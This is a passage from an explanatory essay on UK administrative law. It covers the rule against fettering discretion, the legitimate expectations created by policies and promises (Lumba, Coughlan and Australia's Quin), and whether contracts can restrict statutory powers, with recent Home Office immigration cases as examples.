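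Ministers' power to help Britons in foreign courts comes from the prerogative, not from statute. Lord Carnwath and Lord Mance, with whom two other judges agreed, held that this was decisive. The mere existence of a prerogative power does not require ministers to keep open the possibility of using it in more than one way, so they may adopt a blanket policy. Someone who relies on a published policy of this kind can hold ministers to its terms, but has no right to more flexibility than those terms allow.

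Lord Sumption, who wrote separately, gave a fuller reason. In his view, a statutory discretion comes with a duty to use it one way or the other, and the Act shows which matters are relevant. A common-law power is "a mere power", which ministers need not use at all, and it exists to benefit the public at large rather than any narrower class of people. Nobody therefore has a right to be considered unless ministers have done something to create one. When ministers do use the power, they must still act fairly, rationally and on a correct understanding of the law.

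All five judges dismissed the appeal, but they asked the Foreign Secretary to look again at how the policy applied to Sandiford because, according to the UKSC Blog, they found the Indonesian judgments against her "very disturbing reading".

In *Fettering the Prerogative*, a post on his blog Administrative Law Matters, the academic lawyer Paul Daly criticised this reasoning. He granted that the distinction has an attractive formal logic, but thought that the reasons for the rule apply just as strongly to prerogative powers. It is unfair to refuse ever to consider individual circumstances, and what individuals say may expose flaws in the policy. The person asking for help hardly cares which kind of power the minister would be using. Daly also distinguished giving everyone the same sum, which lets ministers at least claim that everybody is better off, from giving everyone nothing.

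Daly quoted an earlier comment by Perry, who objected on a different ground, one that does not depend on anyone's right to be heard. Prerogative powers exist to serve the public, and Perry asked why the Crown should be free to decide today how it will use a power in the future, when that use may by then plainly fail to serve the public. He found no answer in the judgment. Lord Browne-Wilkinson objected to deciding "now for then" for much the same reason.

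The court's best reply is Lord Sumption's argument that if ministers have no duty even to consider using a power, a policy of never using it takes nothing away from anyone. This is persuasive when ministers leave the power alone, but less so once they have set up a scheme, invited or collected applications, and begun choosing whom to help.

### The Afghans on the leaked list

Ministers were secretly running a scheme of that sort when the Court of Appeal tested the exemption in *AFA & Ors, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2025). In February 2022, somebody at the Ministry of Defence had mistakenly sent out a dataset with the details of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain because of their work with the British. If the Taliban obtained it, between 80,000 and 100,000 people, including family members, would be at risk of torture or death. The ministry learned of the leak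 in August 2023 and obtained an injunction against any mention of it, and a super-injunction against disclosing that the injunction existed.

Moving everyone to Britain would have taken years and cost £2.5 billion to £3 billion, and a large movement of people might itself have revealed the leak. Ministers decided to relocate only those at the highest risk, identified by their past jobs. In April 2024 the High Court held that it was irrational to exclude a former judge and a former BBC journalist simply because their jobs were not on the ministry's list. Ministers then widened the policy to cover high-profile people whose roles put them at equivalent risk. The policy still did not provide for officials to assess anyone's personal circumstances apart from their role.

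AFA had driven armoured vehicles and worked as a security officer on British-funded projects. QP1 had translated vehicle manuals, worked for aid organisations, and gone into hiding after the Taliban searched for him at his brother's house. The ministry refused them both. Neither man knew about the decision or the court case that followed. Special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers, argued for them in closed hearings but could not tell them.

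AFA's advocate argued that ministers had fettered their discretion. Both sides accepted that after *Sandiford* the rule covers only statutory powers, so the court had to decide where this power came from. The advocate suggested that it came from the Immigration Act 1971 or, failing that, section 6 of the Human Rights Act.

Lord Justice Singh, who gave the judgment in *Hippolyte* a few months later, rejected both suggestions. He divided the process into two stages. The Ministry of Defence first decides who is eligible, without acting under the 1971 Act, and the Home Office then issues the visa under that Act. The eligibility policy was therefore an exercise of the prerogative. Section 6 did not change this, because it imposes a duty on authorities to respect human rights but gives them no power. The rule against fettering therefore did not apply.

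Singh supported this conclusion by pointing out that criteria made under the 1971 Act would have to go before Parliament and be public, which everyone agreed was impossible here. This argument is slightly uncomfortable because it comes close to treating the need for secrecy as a reason to think the statute requiring publicity did not apply. The judgment also gives little guidance on whether *Sandiford* was right, because nobody challenged it.

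The earlier High Court ruling shows that people can sometimes defeat a rigid prerogative policy without the rule against fettering. They have to prove that the policy is irrational, which is harder. The former judge and the journalist proved this, but AFA and QP1 did not, because Singh thought ministers could reasonably draw the line at high-profile roles.

After the case became public in October 2025, the men's own lawyers took it to the Supreme Court. According to the UK Supreme Court's case summary, *R (on the application of AFA and others) v Secretary of State* (2026), they argued for the first time that data protection law governed the response to the leak and left no room for the prerogative. The UK Supreme Court's *Permission to Appeal* (2026), a list of its decisions from May 2026, records that three judges refused to hear the appeal because it raised no arguable point of law. Such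 a refusal does not set a precedent.

The uncertainty remains. In June 2026, in the Upper Tribunal's *JR-2026-LON-000743* (2026), Judge Hirst dealt with another Afghan scheme. A family in Britain wanted to use it to bring over a 12-year-old boy who was separated from them when a bomb exploded at Kabul airport. Which court should hear the case depended partly on the source of the power. She saw an "apparent tension" between the Afghan leak decision and two Supreme Court judgments of 2012, which treat control over immigration as entirely statutory.

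Hirst did not have to resolve it, because the Home Office handled both stages of the boy's scheme and she held that applying the policy to an individual was in any event a use of statutory powers. She read the earlier cases as agreeing on that point. But Singh had said that ministers were not exercising a statutory discretion in "formulating and applying" their policy, which is hard to reconcile with her reading. An Afghan's right to have officials consider an exception may currently depend on which department handles the case. That distinction is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy or participation.

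### Only an electronic visa

A policy can also escape the rule if it concerns something other than the choice the rule protects. At the end of 2024 the Home Office replaced the physical immigration documents of millions of people with eVisas, online records of their right to live in Britain. People need this proof to work, rent a home, open a bank account or claim benefits. The Home Office would not issue any other proof, even to people whose eVisas were wrong or inaccessible.

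Two people challenged this in *R (BSC and Suarez) v SSHD* (2026), which Mr Justice Eyre decided in the Administrative Court on 30 March 2026. Computer Weekly's *High Court dismisses judicial review against eVisa system* (2026) describes them as a refugee who had survived trafficking and a vulnerable adult. Their eVisa problems had lasted six and nine months, during which neither could claim the benefits they were entitled to. They argued that the regulations let the Home Secretary issue a document in physical or electronic form, and that she had fettered this discretion by ruling out the physical form in every case.

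Eyre first identified the power that the Home Secretary has to exercise as the power to issue an immigration document. When somebody meets the conditions and applies properly, she must consider issuing one, and she may have a policy about when to do so. He then reasoned that the provisions about physical and electronic documents only give her a means of carrying out that task.

He then asked whether her policy gave up the power. It did not, because she still considered each application and issued documents. The regulations allowed her to use the power by choosing eVisas for everyone. Anyone who objects to the choice of format has to show that it is irrational. Administrative Court Blog's *Fettering Discretion* (2026) calls this the "non-abdicable power test", in which the court looks for the power that its holder may not abandon.

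The test would give a sensible result in *British Oxygen*. The £25 floor decided whether a firm got a grant at all, so the minister had to remain willing to listen. If he had instead insisted on paying every grant by cheque, a firm that preferred cash would have had little ground to complain that he had given up his power to make grants.

But the test depends heavily on how the judge describes the power. The claimants described a single discretion to issue a document in either form, and on that description a policy of never using one form looks like a fetter. Eyre's description follows the regulations, which deal with form in separate paragraphs. So the legislature's intention explains the decision better than participation does, since someone who cannot get into her account has a lot to say about her circumstances, and the Home Office need not consider any of it as a reason to print her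 a card.

On rationality, Eyre accepted that the failures caused real hardship, but the Home Office was working to fix them, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it also needed a backup. According to Computer Weekly, he noticed that officials had sometimes solved a problem only after someone sued or threatened to, and then fairly quickly. He thought this supported both sides. He also confirmed that people can still go to court to make the Home Office correct an eVisa. Lawyers were considering an appeal at the time of Computer Weekly's report.

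### Students from four countries

The Immigration Rules are also exempt, even though ministers make them under a statute. The Home Secretary must lay the rules before Parliament, and either House can disapprove them. In the students' case, Steyn relied on this to explain why the rules may be as rigid as their wording suggests. Parliament granted the discretion but kept some control over how the minister turns it into rules. That control is limited, because if Parliament rejects the rules, ministers only have to revise them, and the people most affected are often abroad and have no vote.

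The Home Secretary must remain willing to consider admitting someone who does not qualify. Since 26 March 2026, nationals of Afghanistan, Cameroon, Myanmar and Sudan have been ineligible for student visas, because a high proportion of students from those countries went on to claim asylum. The Home Office expected the change to reduce student visas by about 4,300 and asylum claims by about 1,300 over 18 months. Seven students, including two doctors with offers from Oxford and an Afghan woman who hoped to study artificial intelligence in England, argued that the Home Secretary had closed her mind to making exceptions.

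They had a fair amount of evidence. In its guidance, the Home Office told caseworkers that they "must refuse" student applications from the four countries. It warned the public that such applications would fail and that it would keep the fee. When King's College London asked about exceptional circumstances, the Home Office replied that there would be no exceptions whatsoever. Other guidance discussed leave outside the rules, but mainly for people who would suffer unjustifiably harsh consequences. That would not obviously include a brilliant researcher or a student who could prove she would go home.

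The High Court dismissed the claim on 12 August 2026. Steyn read the strong statements as referring to applications under the rules, which the Home Secretary was entitled to refuse without exception. None of them showed that the Home Secretary would refuse to consider a request for leave outside the rules. Officials had told ministers in writing that caseworkers could still use their discretion to grant such leave, and the separate guidance did not present harsh consequences as the only ground for granting it.

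None of the seven had made a formal application before the hearing. Three had written on 16 July to ask for leave outside the rules, but they had not paid the fee, and their claim did not challenge any reply. Steyn therefore described the Home Secretary's willingness to listen as untested. The trafficking case a month earlier differed mainly in that the Home Office's own file search had shown how narrowly officials used their power to reopen decisions.

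The two rulings differ on what an authority must tell people. In the trafficking case, Sheldon worried that blunt guidance would deter people from asking at all. In the students' case, Steyn saw nothing wrong with the Home Office not advertising that exceptions were possible. She said it might even be unfair to encourage people to pay non-refundable fees for applications that would mostly fail. The students also complained that the online form asked for a confirmation number that universities were no longer allowed to give them, but their solicitor found that he could continue without one after a warning that the application was likely to fail.

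The difference may be due to what was at stake, and to the fact that the trafficking guidance denied people the reconsideration they wanted. Steyn's approach still leaves a student with the awkward choice of whether to pay £558, plus a health charge that the Home Office refunds if it refuses her, to find out whether anyone will read what she has written. If the refusal cites only her nationality, she will have the evidence that these seven lacked.

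## When a policy or promise binds the authority that made it

In most of the cases so far, the applicant wanted an authority to depart from its policy. But people also sue authorities for departing from a policy or breaking a promise to them. English courts often rule in their favour, even though an authority must always be ready to change its mind.

Courts require an authority to follow its published policy unless it has a good reason to depart from it, and to keep a clear promise unless an overriding public interest justifies breaking it. Lawyers often discuss both duties under the heading of legitimate expectation, a term for an expectation that an authority's promise or practice creates and that a court will protect.

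### A detention policy that nobody could read

The leading case on policies is the UK Supreme Court's *Walumba Lumba v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011). The Home Secretary has a statutory power to detain foreign nationals who have finished a prison sentence while officials arrange to deport them. Under the published policy, officials were supposed to start from a presumption of release, but between 2006 and 2008 they followed a secret policy of detaining nearly everyone.

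Two of the men they detained, Walumba Lumba and Kadian Mighty, sued for false imprisonment. The UK Constitutional Law Association's case note *Lumba v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011) records that the court found their detention unlawful because it was based on an unpublished policy that was inconsistent with the published one. The men received only nominal damages because officials could have lawfully detained them under the published policy. Three of the nine judges dissented.

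The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) reports that none of the judges objected to the Home Secretary having a policy on detention. The secret policy was unlawful because it left almost no room for release, which made it a fetter on discretion, and because it contradicted what the Home Office had told the public.

The Law Gazette's law report *Damages* sets out the duty to follow a published policy unless there are good reasons not to. An authority must publish what people need to know to make informed representations before it makes a decision about them, but it need not publish every policy. The rule against fettering also depends on publication, because people cannot argue for an exception to a policy they have not seen.

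Two months later, in *Kambadzi*, the Supreme Court held that the Home Office had also acted unlawfully by detaining a man without the regular reviews its policy required. Knights (2011), in *Case Comment*, thought the two rulings put the duty beyond doubt.

### A home for life

A promise to a particular person can bind an authority more tightly than a policy. Pamela Coughlan, severely disabled after a road accident, lived in Newcourt Hospital in Devon, which the health authority wanted to close. In 1993 she and seven other patients moved to Mardon House, a purpose-built unit. The authority assured them that it would be their "home for life", according to the Legal Action Group's case summary, *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*. Five years later the authority decided to close Mardon House as well.

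A summary under the same title by Disability Rights UK gives the authority's reasons. The authority thought the home had become uneconomic. It also believed that changes in the law had moved general nursing care from health authorities to councils' social services departments, and that it therefore no longer had the power to provide such care. It concluded that it could break the promise if that seemed reasonable. It had also decided that Coughlan no longer qualified for continuing care from the health service, so she would have to rely on council accommodation.

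Coughlan won in the High Court, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the authority's appeal on 16 July 1999. The judges held that a council could provide some nursing as a social service, but not the kind Coughlan needed (O'Hanlon, 1999, *NHS not liable for all nursing care*). The authority had therefore misread the law, and it lost one of its main reasons for moving her.

The judges reasoned that how closely a court examines an authority's change of mind depends on what the authority led people to expect. If it only announced a policy, it must consider that policy before changing it, and the court will intervene only if the change is irrational. If it promised to consult people, the court will normally make it consult them. If it promised one person or a few people a lasting benefit, in a way that resembles a contract, the court itself weighs fairness to them against the authority's public-interest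 reasons for changing course.

Coughlan had a promise of this last kind. It concerned her home, and she had relied on it when she left the hospital. Few people had received the promise, and the consequences of keeping it were likely to be only financial. The authority replied that Mardon House cost far too much to run and left less money for other patients. The judges were willing to consider its assessment closely, but the authority had not weighed the promise properly or offered Coughlan anywhere comparable to live. They found no overriding public interest and held that moving her would be so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power. The move would also breach her right to respect for her home under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, as the Legal Action Group notes.

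Coughlan did not win an absolute right to stay. The judges left open what would happen if the authority offered her something reasonably equivalent and then made a properly considered decision to close the home. They also held that a health authority does not normally have to assess patients' needs before deciding to close a facility.

### How an authority can change course

The law requires authorities to keep an open mind and to stick to what they have said. These duties are compatible because an authority may depart from what it has said if it has a good enough reason.

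Suppose the street-trading council also publishes a policy of normally granting licences for pitches more than a hundred metres from a school. A trader applies for a pitch 150 metres away. Officials must first recognise that the policy favours her. They may then refuse her only if they have a good reason, such as a dangerous crossing beside the pitch. The duty in *Lumba* requires them to follow the policy unless they have such a reason, and the rule against fettering requires them to take any such reason into account.

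An authority needs a stronger reason to change course when it has made a promise. Suppose the council had told one trader that she could keep her pitch until she retired, and she had spent her savings on a van. It could still move her, but only if it showed that the public interest outweighed the unfairness to her. A court would be very unlikely to accept councillors' new preference for an empty pavement as a good enough reason, but it might well accept that ambulances could not get through. A promise has this effect only if it is clear and unqualified, and the council cannot normally give itself a power it lacks by promising to use it.

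People who only hope that a general policy will last get much less protection. In *Hargreaves* (1997), prisoners had learned at the start of their sentences that they could apply for home leave after serving a third of their time. The Home Secretary then raised the threshold to half. The Court of Appeal held that each prisoner could expect only individual consideration under whatever policy was in force at the time.

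*Coughlan* is still in some tension with the rule against fettering. In a fettering case, the authority judges whether somebody deserves an exception, and the court mainly checks that it genuinely considered the question. In *Coughlan*, the court itself weighed the promise against the health authority's reason for breaking it. The authority was free to change its mind, but even if it had thought hard about its promise and decided that the savings mattered more, it could have lost because the judges disagreed.

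### What promises and policies have in common

Some academic lawyers have concluded that the doctrine of legitimate expectation is incoherent and should be broken up, because they saw no reason why only promises, practices and policies should create such expectations. Ahmed and Perry (2014), in *The Coherence of the Doctrine of Legitimate Expectations*, answer that all three involve rules. A policy is a rule, and a promise triggers the ordinary rule that people should keep their promises. A practice can become a rule if officials treat it as a standard they ought to meet. For Ahmed and Perry, someone has a legitimate expectation when a rule of one of these kinds binds the authority to act in some way.

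This helps to explain how someone can have a legitimate expectation based on a policy they did not know about. In *Rashid* (2005), officials rejected an Iraqi Kurd's asylum claim because he could move safely to the Kurdish autonomous zone. The Home Office had a policy against refusing asylum on that ground, but he did not know about it. The Court of Appeal still held that the refusal defeated his legitimate expectation. If the doctrine is about rules that bind the authority, his ignorance does not matter.

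Ahmed and Perry draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz to deal with the rule against fettering. On his account, a rule gives a person both a reason to act and a reason to disregard some opposing considerations. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house does not reconsider because the weather is good for the beach, but does reconsider if a child falls ill. If an authority's promises work the same way, a promise can bind the authority without removing its discretion. The authority would have to disregard small savings as a reason to break the promise, but could still weigh a serious public need.

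Some cases require a more serious need than others. In *Nadarajah* (2005), which Ahmed and Perry quote, Lord Justice Laws said that the law requires an authority to honour a promise or practice unless it has a good reason not to. He added that a claimant faces "a steeper climb" in some cases, especially those that raise broad questions of national policy. This partly answers the worry about judges doing the weighing, because they do less of it when a decision affects many people who are not in court.

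Mark Elliott, a constitutional lawyer at Cambridge, criticised the courts for not requiring the claimant to know of the policy. It is odd to say that the Home Office disappointed an expectation the man in *Rashid* never had. He could more naturally complain that it treated him differently from other people in his position. On this view, courts enforce policies to ensure consistency and promises to protect trust, and should keep these two grounds separate.

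The Supreme Court has since moved some way towards the critics. In *Mandalia* (2015), it described the duty to follow policy as related to legitimate expectation but free-standing. This counts against treating the two as one doctrine, but it does little to weaken Ahmed and Perry's answer on fettering, which works equally well if the duties are separate.

### The ban on Palestine Action

A court must decide what a policy means before it can hold anyone to it. In 2026 two English courts disagreed about what a policy meant in a case that affected hundreds of criminal prosecutions. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, the Home Secretary "may" proscribe, or ban, an organisation she believes is concerned in terrorism. In June 2025 she decided to ban Palestine Action, a group that had caused serious damage at defence companies' premises and had just broken into an air base and sprayed paint on two military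 planes. The ban made it a crime to belong to the group or invite support for it. Huda Ammori, one of the group's founders, sought judicial review.

The Home Secretary's policy on bans used the words "other factors including" to introduce five factors she would consider, among them the scale of a group's activities and the threat it posed to the UK. Her officials advised that a ban would give the police more ways to disrupt Palestine Action. In *Huda Ammori -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), three High Court judges ruled on 13 February that she had breached her own policy by counting this advantage as a reason for the ban.

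*The High Court's judgment in the Palestine Action case*, a post on Elliott's blog Public Law for Everyone, explains the judges' reasoning. They thought the policy was meant to limit the use of the power, because not every group that qualifies for a ban should receive one. Any extra factor therefore had to help explain why this particular group needed to be banned. Banning any group gives the police new powers against it, so that advantage could not normally count. Elliott found the logic neat but thought it rested on a narrow reading of the policy.

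Luo and Tan, in *Non-Textual, Purposive Limits on Policy?*, published five days after the ruling, went further and argued that there was no breach, because the word "including" shows that the list is open and nothing in the text excludes the practical effects of a ban. They also doubted that the policy was meant to limit the Home Secretary, since most of the document describes groups already banned and to them it read more like a brochure for the public. They argued that she would have passed even the judges' test, because her officials had explained why a ban would help against Palestine Action specifically, given its covert methods and its ability to recruit online.

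On 15 June, the Court of Appeal largely agreed with them in *Ammori v SSHD* (2026). The five judges held that the list was meant to tell the public about some of the relevant factors and did not restrict the Home Secretary to factors of a similar kind. They called policies guides, not rules, and warned against reading them in an "excessively analytical way". They also pointed out that a ban's practical effects can count against it. For example, a ban will achieve little if nearly all of a group's members live abroad. The judges also reversed the High Court's separate finding that the ban was disproportionate.

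Ammori appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case on 4 and 5 November and reserved its decision, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). The court had not ruled by early December.

Even if the Court of Appeal's reading stands, the duty in *Lumba* is unaffected. The judges found that the Home Secretary had followed her policy, so they did not have to decide whether a minister who departs from a policy must say so. The High Court had required any departure to be express and for a sufficient reason, as Luo and Tan note. But the appeal shows how little a loosely worded policy binds its author. A minister who puts "including" before a list keeps most of her freedom, and people affected by her decisions learn less about what she will do.

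Commentators also disagree about why breaching the policy would have made the ban unlawful. Public Law for Everyone treats this as a purely domestic law question. Keenan and Smith (2026), in *Proscription, Proportion, and Palestine Action*, trace it to the European Convention, under which the state may restrict free speech only as "prescribed by law". On their reading, the High Court thought a ban contrary to the published policy failed this requirement. Their reading would not explain *Coughlan*, where the judges treated the broken promise as an abuse of power at common law as well as a breach of the Convention.

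### The magistrate who had to compete

Australian courts are much less willing to hold an authority to its word. In the 1980s New South Wales replaced its old magistrates' courts with new ones, so the sitting magistrates needed new appointments. The government reappointed nearly all of them but passed over a few, including Mr Quin, without letting them answer allegations against them. After a court found this unfair, Quin wanted the Attorney-General to apply the same test to him as to the others, which was only whether they were fit for the job. By then the Attorney-General had adopted a policy of appointing the best candidates and intended to compare Quin with the other applicants.

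In *Attorney-General (NSW) v Quin* (1990), the High Court of Australia ruled for the Attorney-General by three votes to two. Chief Justice Mason reasoned that the executive cannot use a promise to prevent itself from later exercising a discretion in the public interest. Making the Attorney-General apply the abandoned policy would stop him from choosing the best magistrates. Justice Brennan relied more on the limits of the courts' own role. Courts enforce the legal limits of a power, but whoever holds the power decides how best to use it, even when the result is unjust. The dissenters thought that fairness required the Attorney-General to consider Quin without making him compete.

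In Australia, a person who expects an authority to keep a promise may still be entitled to a fair hearing before the authority breaks it, but a court will not enforce the promise itself. Australian judges have since criticised *Coughlan* for going further.

*Quin* is a weak test of the difference between English and Australian law, because an English court might have reached the same result. The choice of magistrates affects the whole public, and nobody had promised Quin a post for life. The difference would matter more to someone in Coughlan's position. In Australia, she could probably have required the authority to hear her before it closed the home, but not to keep the home open.

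### A ten-year subsidy and a smaller budget

Suppose an English council sends a small theatre a letter promising it £60,000 a year for ten years. There is no contract, but the council has the power to make such grants. The theatre signs a ten-year lease because of the letter. In the fourth year, the council's budget falls from £90 million to £60 million.

The council has to consider the promise and the budget together. It acts unlawfully if officials cancel every grant without considering the promise, or if councillors fetter their discretion by saying the promise binds them and refusing to discuss the theatre's grant.

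The theatre's grant is only 0.2 per cent of the £30 million the council has to save, but that is a weak argument on its own because almost any grant is a small part of a council's budget. The number of others who hold the same promise matters more. If the theatre is alone, its case looks fairly similar to Coughlan's, because the council made a definite promise to one recipient, which relied on it. If the council made the same promise to 200 groups, the grants cost £12 million a year, or two fifths of the savings it needs. A judge who enforced them all would in effect be telling the council to cut something else, perhaps libraries or home care.

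Even alone, the theatre has a weaker case than Coughlan did. It may lose its premises, but nobody will lose a home, and a council that has lost a third of its income has a stronger reason to break its promise than a health authority with an expensive building. The council should still find out how much the theatre owes on its lease, and whether a smaller grant or a year's notice would let it survive. If councillors consider all this and then end the grant for reasons they can explain, a court will probably uphold the decision. If they end it without notice and never mention the letter in their papers, the theatre should win, although the council could then reconsider and lawfully end the grant.

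## Contracts that restrict a statutory power

The theatre with the ten-year subsidy had only a letter. If the council had signed a contract, the theatre would have argued that the council must honour it, and the council would have replied that it had no power to bind later councillors.

Taken literally, the council's argument would rule out nearly every contract. *Contracting with governments* (2019), a note by the Australian law firm Allens, points out that anyone who promises to do something in the future gives up some freedom to do something else. A council that leases a library building for twenty years can't move the library in year five without paying rent on an empty building. But choosing that building was itself a use of discretion, and a rule against all limits on future choice would have prevented it.

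Courts recognised early that public bodies have to be able to commit themselves. In 1871 the House of Lords ordered a body of improvement commissioners to carry out a settlement they had backed out of. The commissioners had voted fourteen to thirteen to accept an offer to settle a lawsuit, then withdrew because they thought the deal would harm the public.

English courts use the incompatibility test to decide whether a contract can restrict a statutory power. Such a contract is void only if it conflicts with the purpose for which the authority holds its powers. An authority may therefore promise not to use one of its powers in a particular way, as long as it can still do the job Parliament gave it.

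### Sheds at Ayr, lavatories at Bournemouth

The test grew out of *Oswald v Ayr Harbour Trustees*, an 1883 House of Lords case. Parliament had set up trustees to run the harbour at Ayr and allowed them to take land compulsorily for wharves, buildings and roads. They took a piece of Oswald's land next to the harbour. Building on it could cut off the rest of his land from the water, and they would have to compensate him for that. During the arbitration over the amount, they offered to bind themselves not to put sheds or warehouses there and to maintain a road beside his remaining land. According to *Ayr Harbour Trustees v Oswald*, a case note by the Scottish access charity ScotWays, they wanted to limit the compensation. Oswald objected to the offer.

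The Lords held that the trustees had no power to make the promise. Oswald was entitled to compensation on the basis that they might cut off his frontage at any time. Lord Blackburn reasoned that Parliament lets a body take land without the owner's consent because it thinks a certain use of the land will benefit the public. Parliament entrusts the power to that body and its successors, so a contract that stops them from using the power is void.

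The trustees were in effect offering to limit their successors' freedom instead of paying part of a debt. The High Court of Australia rejected a similar arrangement in 1919. The Crown had taken land for a public park and owed compensation. The minister for lands took steps to end the land's status as a park and agreed that it would then be auctioned, with the price settling the claim. The agreement was invalid partly because the Act did not authorise the minister to fetter his discretion in advance.

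At Ayr the landowner, not the public body, relied on the rule. Private parties still try to do this. Colin Biggers & Paisley (2020), an Australian law firm, describes a council that sued a developer for failing to advance a subdivision the two had agreed on. The developer replied that their deed unlawfully fettered the council.

In *Stourcliffe Estates v Bournemouth Corporation* (1910), the Court of Appeal held the corporation to a promise that restricted its statutory power. Bournemouth had bought land for a public park and promised the seller not to build on it, apart from such things as a bandstand, summer houses and shelters. It later wanted to put up public lavatories there, and it had a statutory power to build them in its parks.

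Lord Justice Devlin explained the difference half a century later in *Blake v Hendon Corporation* (1962). A man who sells a council part of his land for a pleasure ground might not want a refreshment pavilion on his boundary. The council can promise not to build one there, despite its statutory power to do so, unless the pleasure ground needs a pavilion in that spot. Lavatories were not essential to the park at Bournemouth, because people could enjoy it without them.

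This does not fully explain why the trustees at Ayr lost. A harbour can make good use of a strip of land with a road and no sheds, and the Lords did not require proof that the trustees would ever need a warehouse there. The purpose of each promise may distinguish the cases better. Bournemouth made its promise as part of the purchase of its park. The trustees could take Oswald's land without promising anything, and they made their promise only to get it more cheaply.

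The House of Lords narrowed the Ayr decision in *Birkdale v Southport* (1926). A company with statutory powers to supply electricity in Birkdale had promised not to charge more than customers paid in neighbouring Southport. It later argued that the promise was void because it restricted the company's power to set prices. Lord Birkenhead accepted the general rule, but the company lost because nobody had shown that the promise would prevent it from supplying electricity, even though it might reduce its profits. Lord Sumner contrasted this with the trustees at Ayr, who in his view had given up part of their "statutory birthright".

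### How likely the conflict has to be

The electricity company could have argued that coal might become so expensive that charging Southport's prices would bankrupt it. An authority can nearly always imagine a future in which it needs its freedom back, so if an imagined conflict were enough, nearly every contract that restricts a statutory power would fail the incompatibility test.

The House of Lords dealt with this in *British Transport Commission v Westmorland County Council* (1958), which concerned a public footpath over a railway bridge. The commission, which ran the nationalised railways, argued that a railway body could not give the public a permanent right of way because it might later need to alter or remove the bridge. The Lords treated incompatibility as a question of fact that depended on whether a conflict was reasonably foreseeable. A merely conceivable conflict was not enough,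 and the footpath remained public.

Courts apply the same reasoning whenever a right might interfere with a public function, even if, as in that case, nobody has made a contract. West Beach lies within the working harbour at Newhaven in Sussex, and local people wanted the county council to register it as a village green because they had used it for at least twenty years. Registration would have protected that use permanently. Estates Gazette reports that an earlier ruling followed the railway case and held that the public could not acquire rights "reasonably foreseeably inconsistent" with the harbour's statutory powers. In 2015 the Supreme Court also ruled for the harbour company, holding that people had used the beach with the company's implied permission, which was enough to defeat the claim. According to UKSC Blog, a majority also thought that the legislation on village greens did not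 allow registration that was incompatible with another statutory function.

The judges limited this second ground. The law firm Walker Morris (2015) notes that a public body cannot block the registration of a village green merely because it owns the land and has a statutory power to develop it. Newhaven's owner had a stronger case because it held the beach as part of a working port.

A court applying the test to a contract must therefore identify the purpose for which the authority holds the land or power, and ask whether the contract conflicts with that purpose or foreseeably will. Suppose the street-trading council sells a plot to the owner of the shopping centre and promises to put no kiosks in the small park next door. The land can still be used as a park, so the promise should stand. The council's other promise, to license no traders on the street outside for ten years, is much more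 doubtful. The licensing power exists so that the council can decide who may trade there, and the council would give up that decision for the whole period. The council can also easily foresee that someone will apply for a licence.

### An airfield for 99 years

In the 1930s Wolverhampton Corporation sold land beside its municipal airfield to an aircraft manufacturer and gave the company the right to use the airfield for at least 99 years. By 1970 the corporation wanted to build houses there. The company asked a court to make the corporation keep the airfield open, and the corporation argued that the grant fettered its powers over its own land.

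Vice-Chancellor Pennycuick rejected the corporation's argument. In his view, the cases on fettering concern authorities that try to restrict the future use of a power other than by validly using a power. Wolverhampton had already used its power to dispose of land. When an authority sells or leases land, the rights of the buyer or tenant limit what the authority can do next, and if that were a fetter, no council could grant a long lease.

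The company still did not get its order, because under ordinary contract law courts do not order anyone to carry on a business (*Dowty Boulton Paul Ltd v Wolverhampton Corporation* (1971)). But the company's right was substantial. *Dowty Boulton Paul Ltd v Wolverhampton Corporation (No 2)* (1976), a later report from the same dispute, describes it as allowing the company to enter and mow enough grass to keep runways open if the corporation stopped using the airfield.

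Pennycuick's distinction works well for leases and sales, but it is partly circular. Any authority that signs a contract is using a power to make contracts. The trustees at Ayr could have said the same about their promise if they had a valid power to give it, but whether they had that power was the point in dispute. A judge must therefore still decide whether the authority used its power validly, and usually does so by looking at the purpose of the power.

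### Promises that nobody wrote down

Sometimes an authority makes an ordinary contract and then uses a public power in a way that deprives the other party of the contract's benefit. The contract has no term about the power, so the other party asks the court to find an unwritten promise not to use it, but courts usually refuse.

In *William Cory v London Corporation* (1951), a barge company had a long contract to take away the City's rubbish by river. The corporation, which was also the port's health authority, later made byelaws that required barges carrying refuse to have better covers than the contract called for. Refitting the barges would have been expensive, and the company argued that the corporation had broken an implied promise not to make the contract more burdensome in this way. The Court of Appeal held that there was no such promise, because the corporation could not validly have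 agreed to restrict its power to make byelaws even in express terms.

In *Commissioners of Crown Lands v Page* (1960), the Crown sued a tenant for rent on a property that a government department had requisitioned under emergency powers in 1945 and kept for about ten years. The tenant argued that her landlord had evicted her. A lease ordinarily includes a promise that the landlord will leave the tenant in possession, but the Court of Appeal held that the Crown had not promised anything about how it would use its powers for the public good, so the tenant owed the rent. Lord Justice Devlin doubted whether the Crown could have given up those powers even expressly.

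In these rulings, the courts refused to imply a promise and left the written contract unchanged, which is why the Crown could still collect its rent. The other party bears the loss, even though it has not breached the contract and probably did not allow for the loss in the price. Under the incompatibility test, by contrast, the court finds a promise and strikes it down, which may also invalidate the rest of the contract.

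*Government contracts and future discretions* (Hogg, 2019), by an Australian lawyer, treats *Page* as authority that only clear words can make a government contract restrict executive action. Hogg also quotes an Australian judge who went further. On that judge's approach, even a clause that appears to restrict a discretion is void only if it prevents the authority from using the discretion properly. The court instead reads the clause as allowing the authority not to perform when performance would be inconsistent with proper use of the power. This keeps the contract valid but gives the other party rather little to rely on.

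I think courts' refusal to imply promises is easiest to defend when the authority acts for the public generally. The City's byelaws protected the port from loose rubbish, whoever was carrying it. If the corporation had made them to escape an expensive contract, the company could have complained that the corporation had used its power for an improper purpose. Blackpool did that when it punished a solicitor for suing it.

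### The flats at Fulham Court

A council that had expressly restricted itself could not rely on *Cory* and *Page*. In 1986 the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham wanted to turn Fulham Court, a run-down estate of 372 flats, from rented council housing into owner-occupied homes. It planned to sell the estate in stages, starting with Block A, a building of 32 flats, to the housebuilder Barratt.

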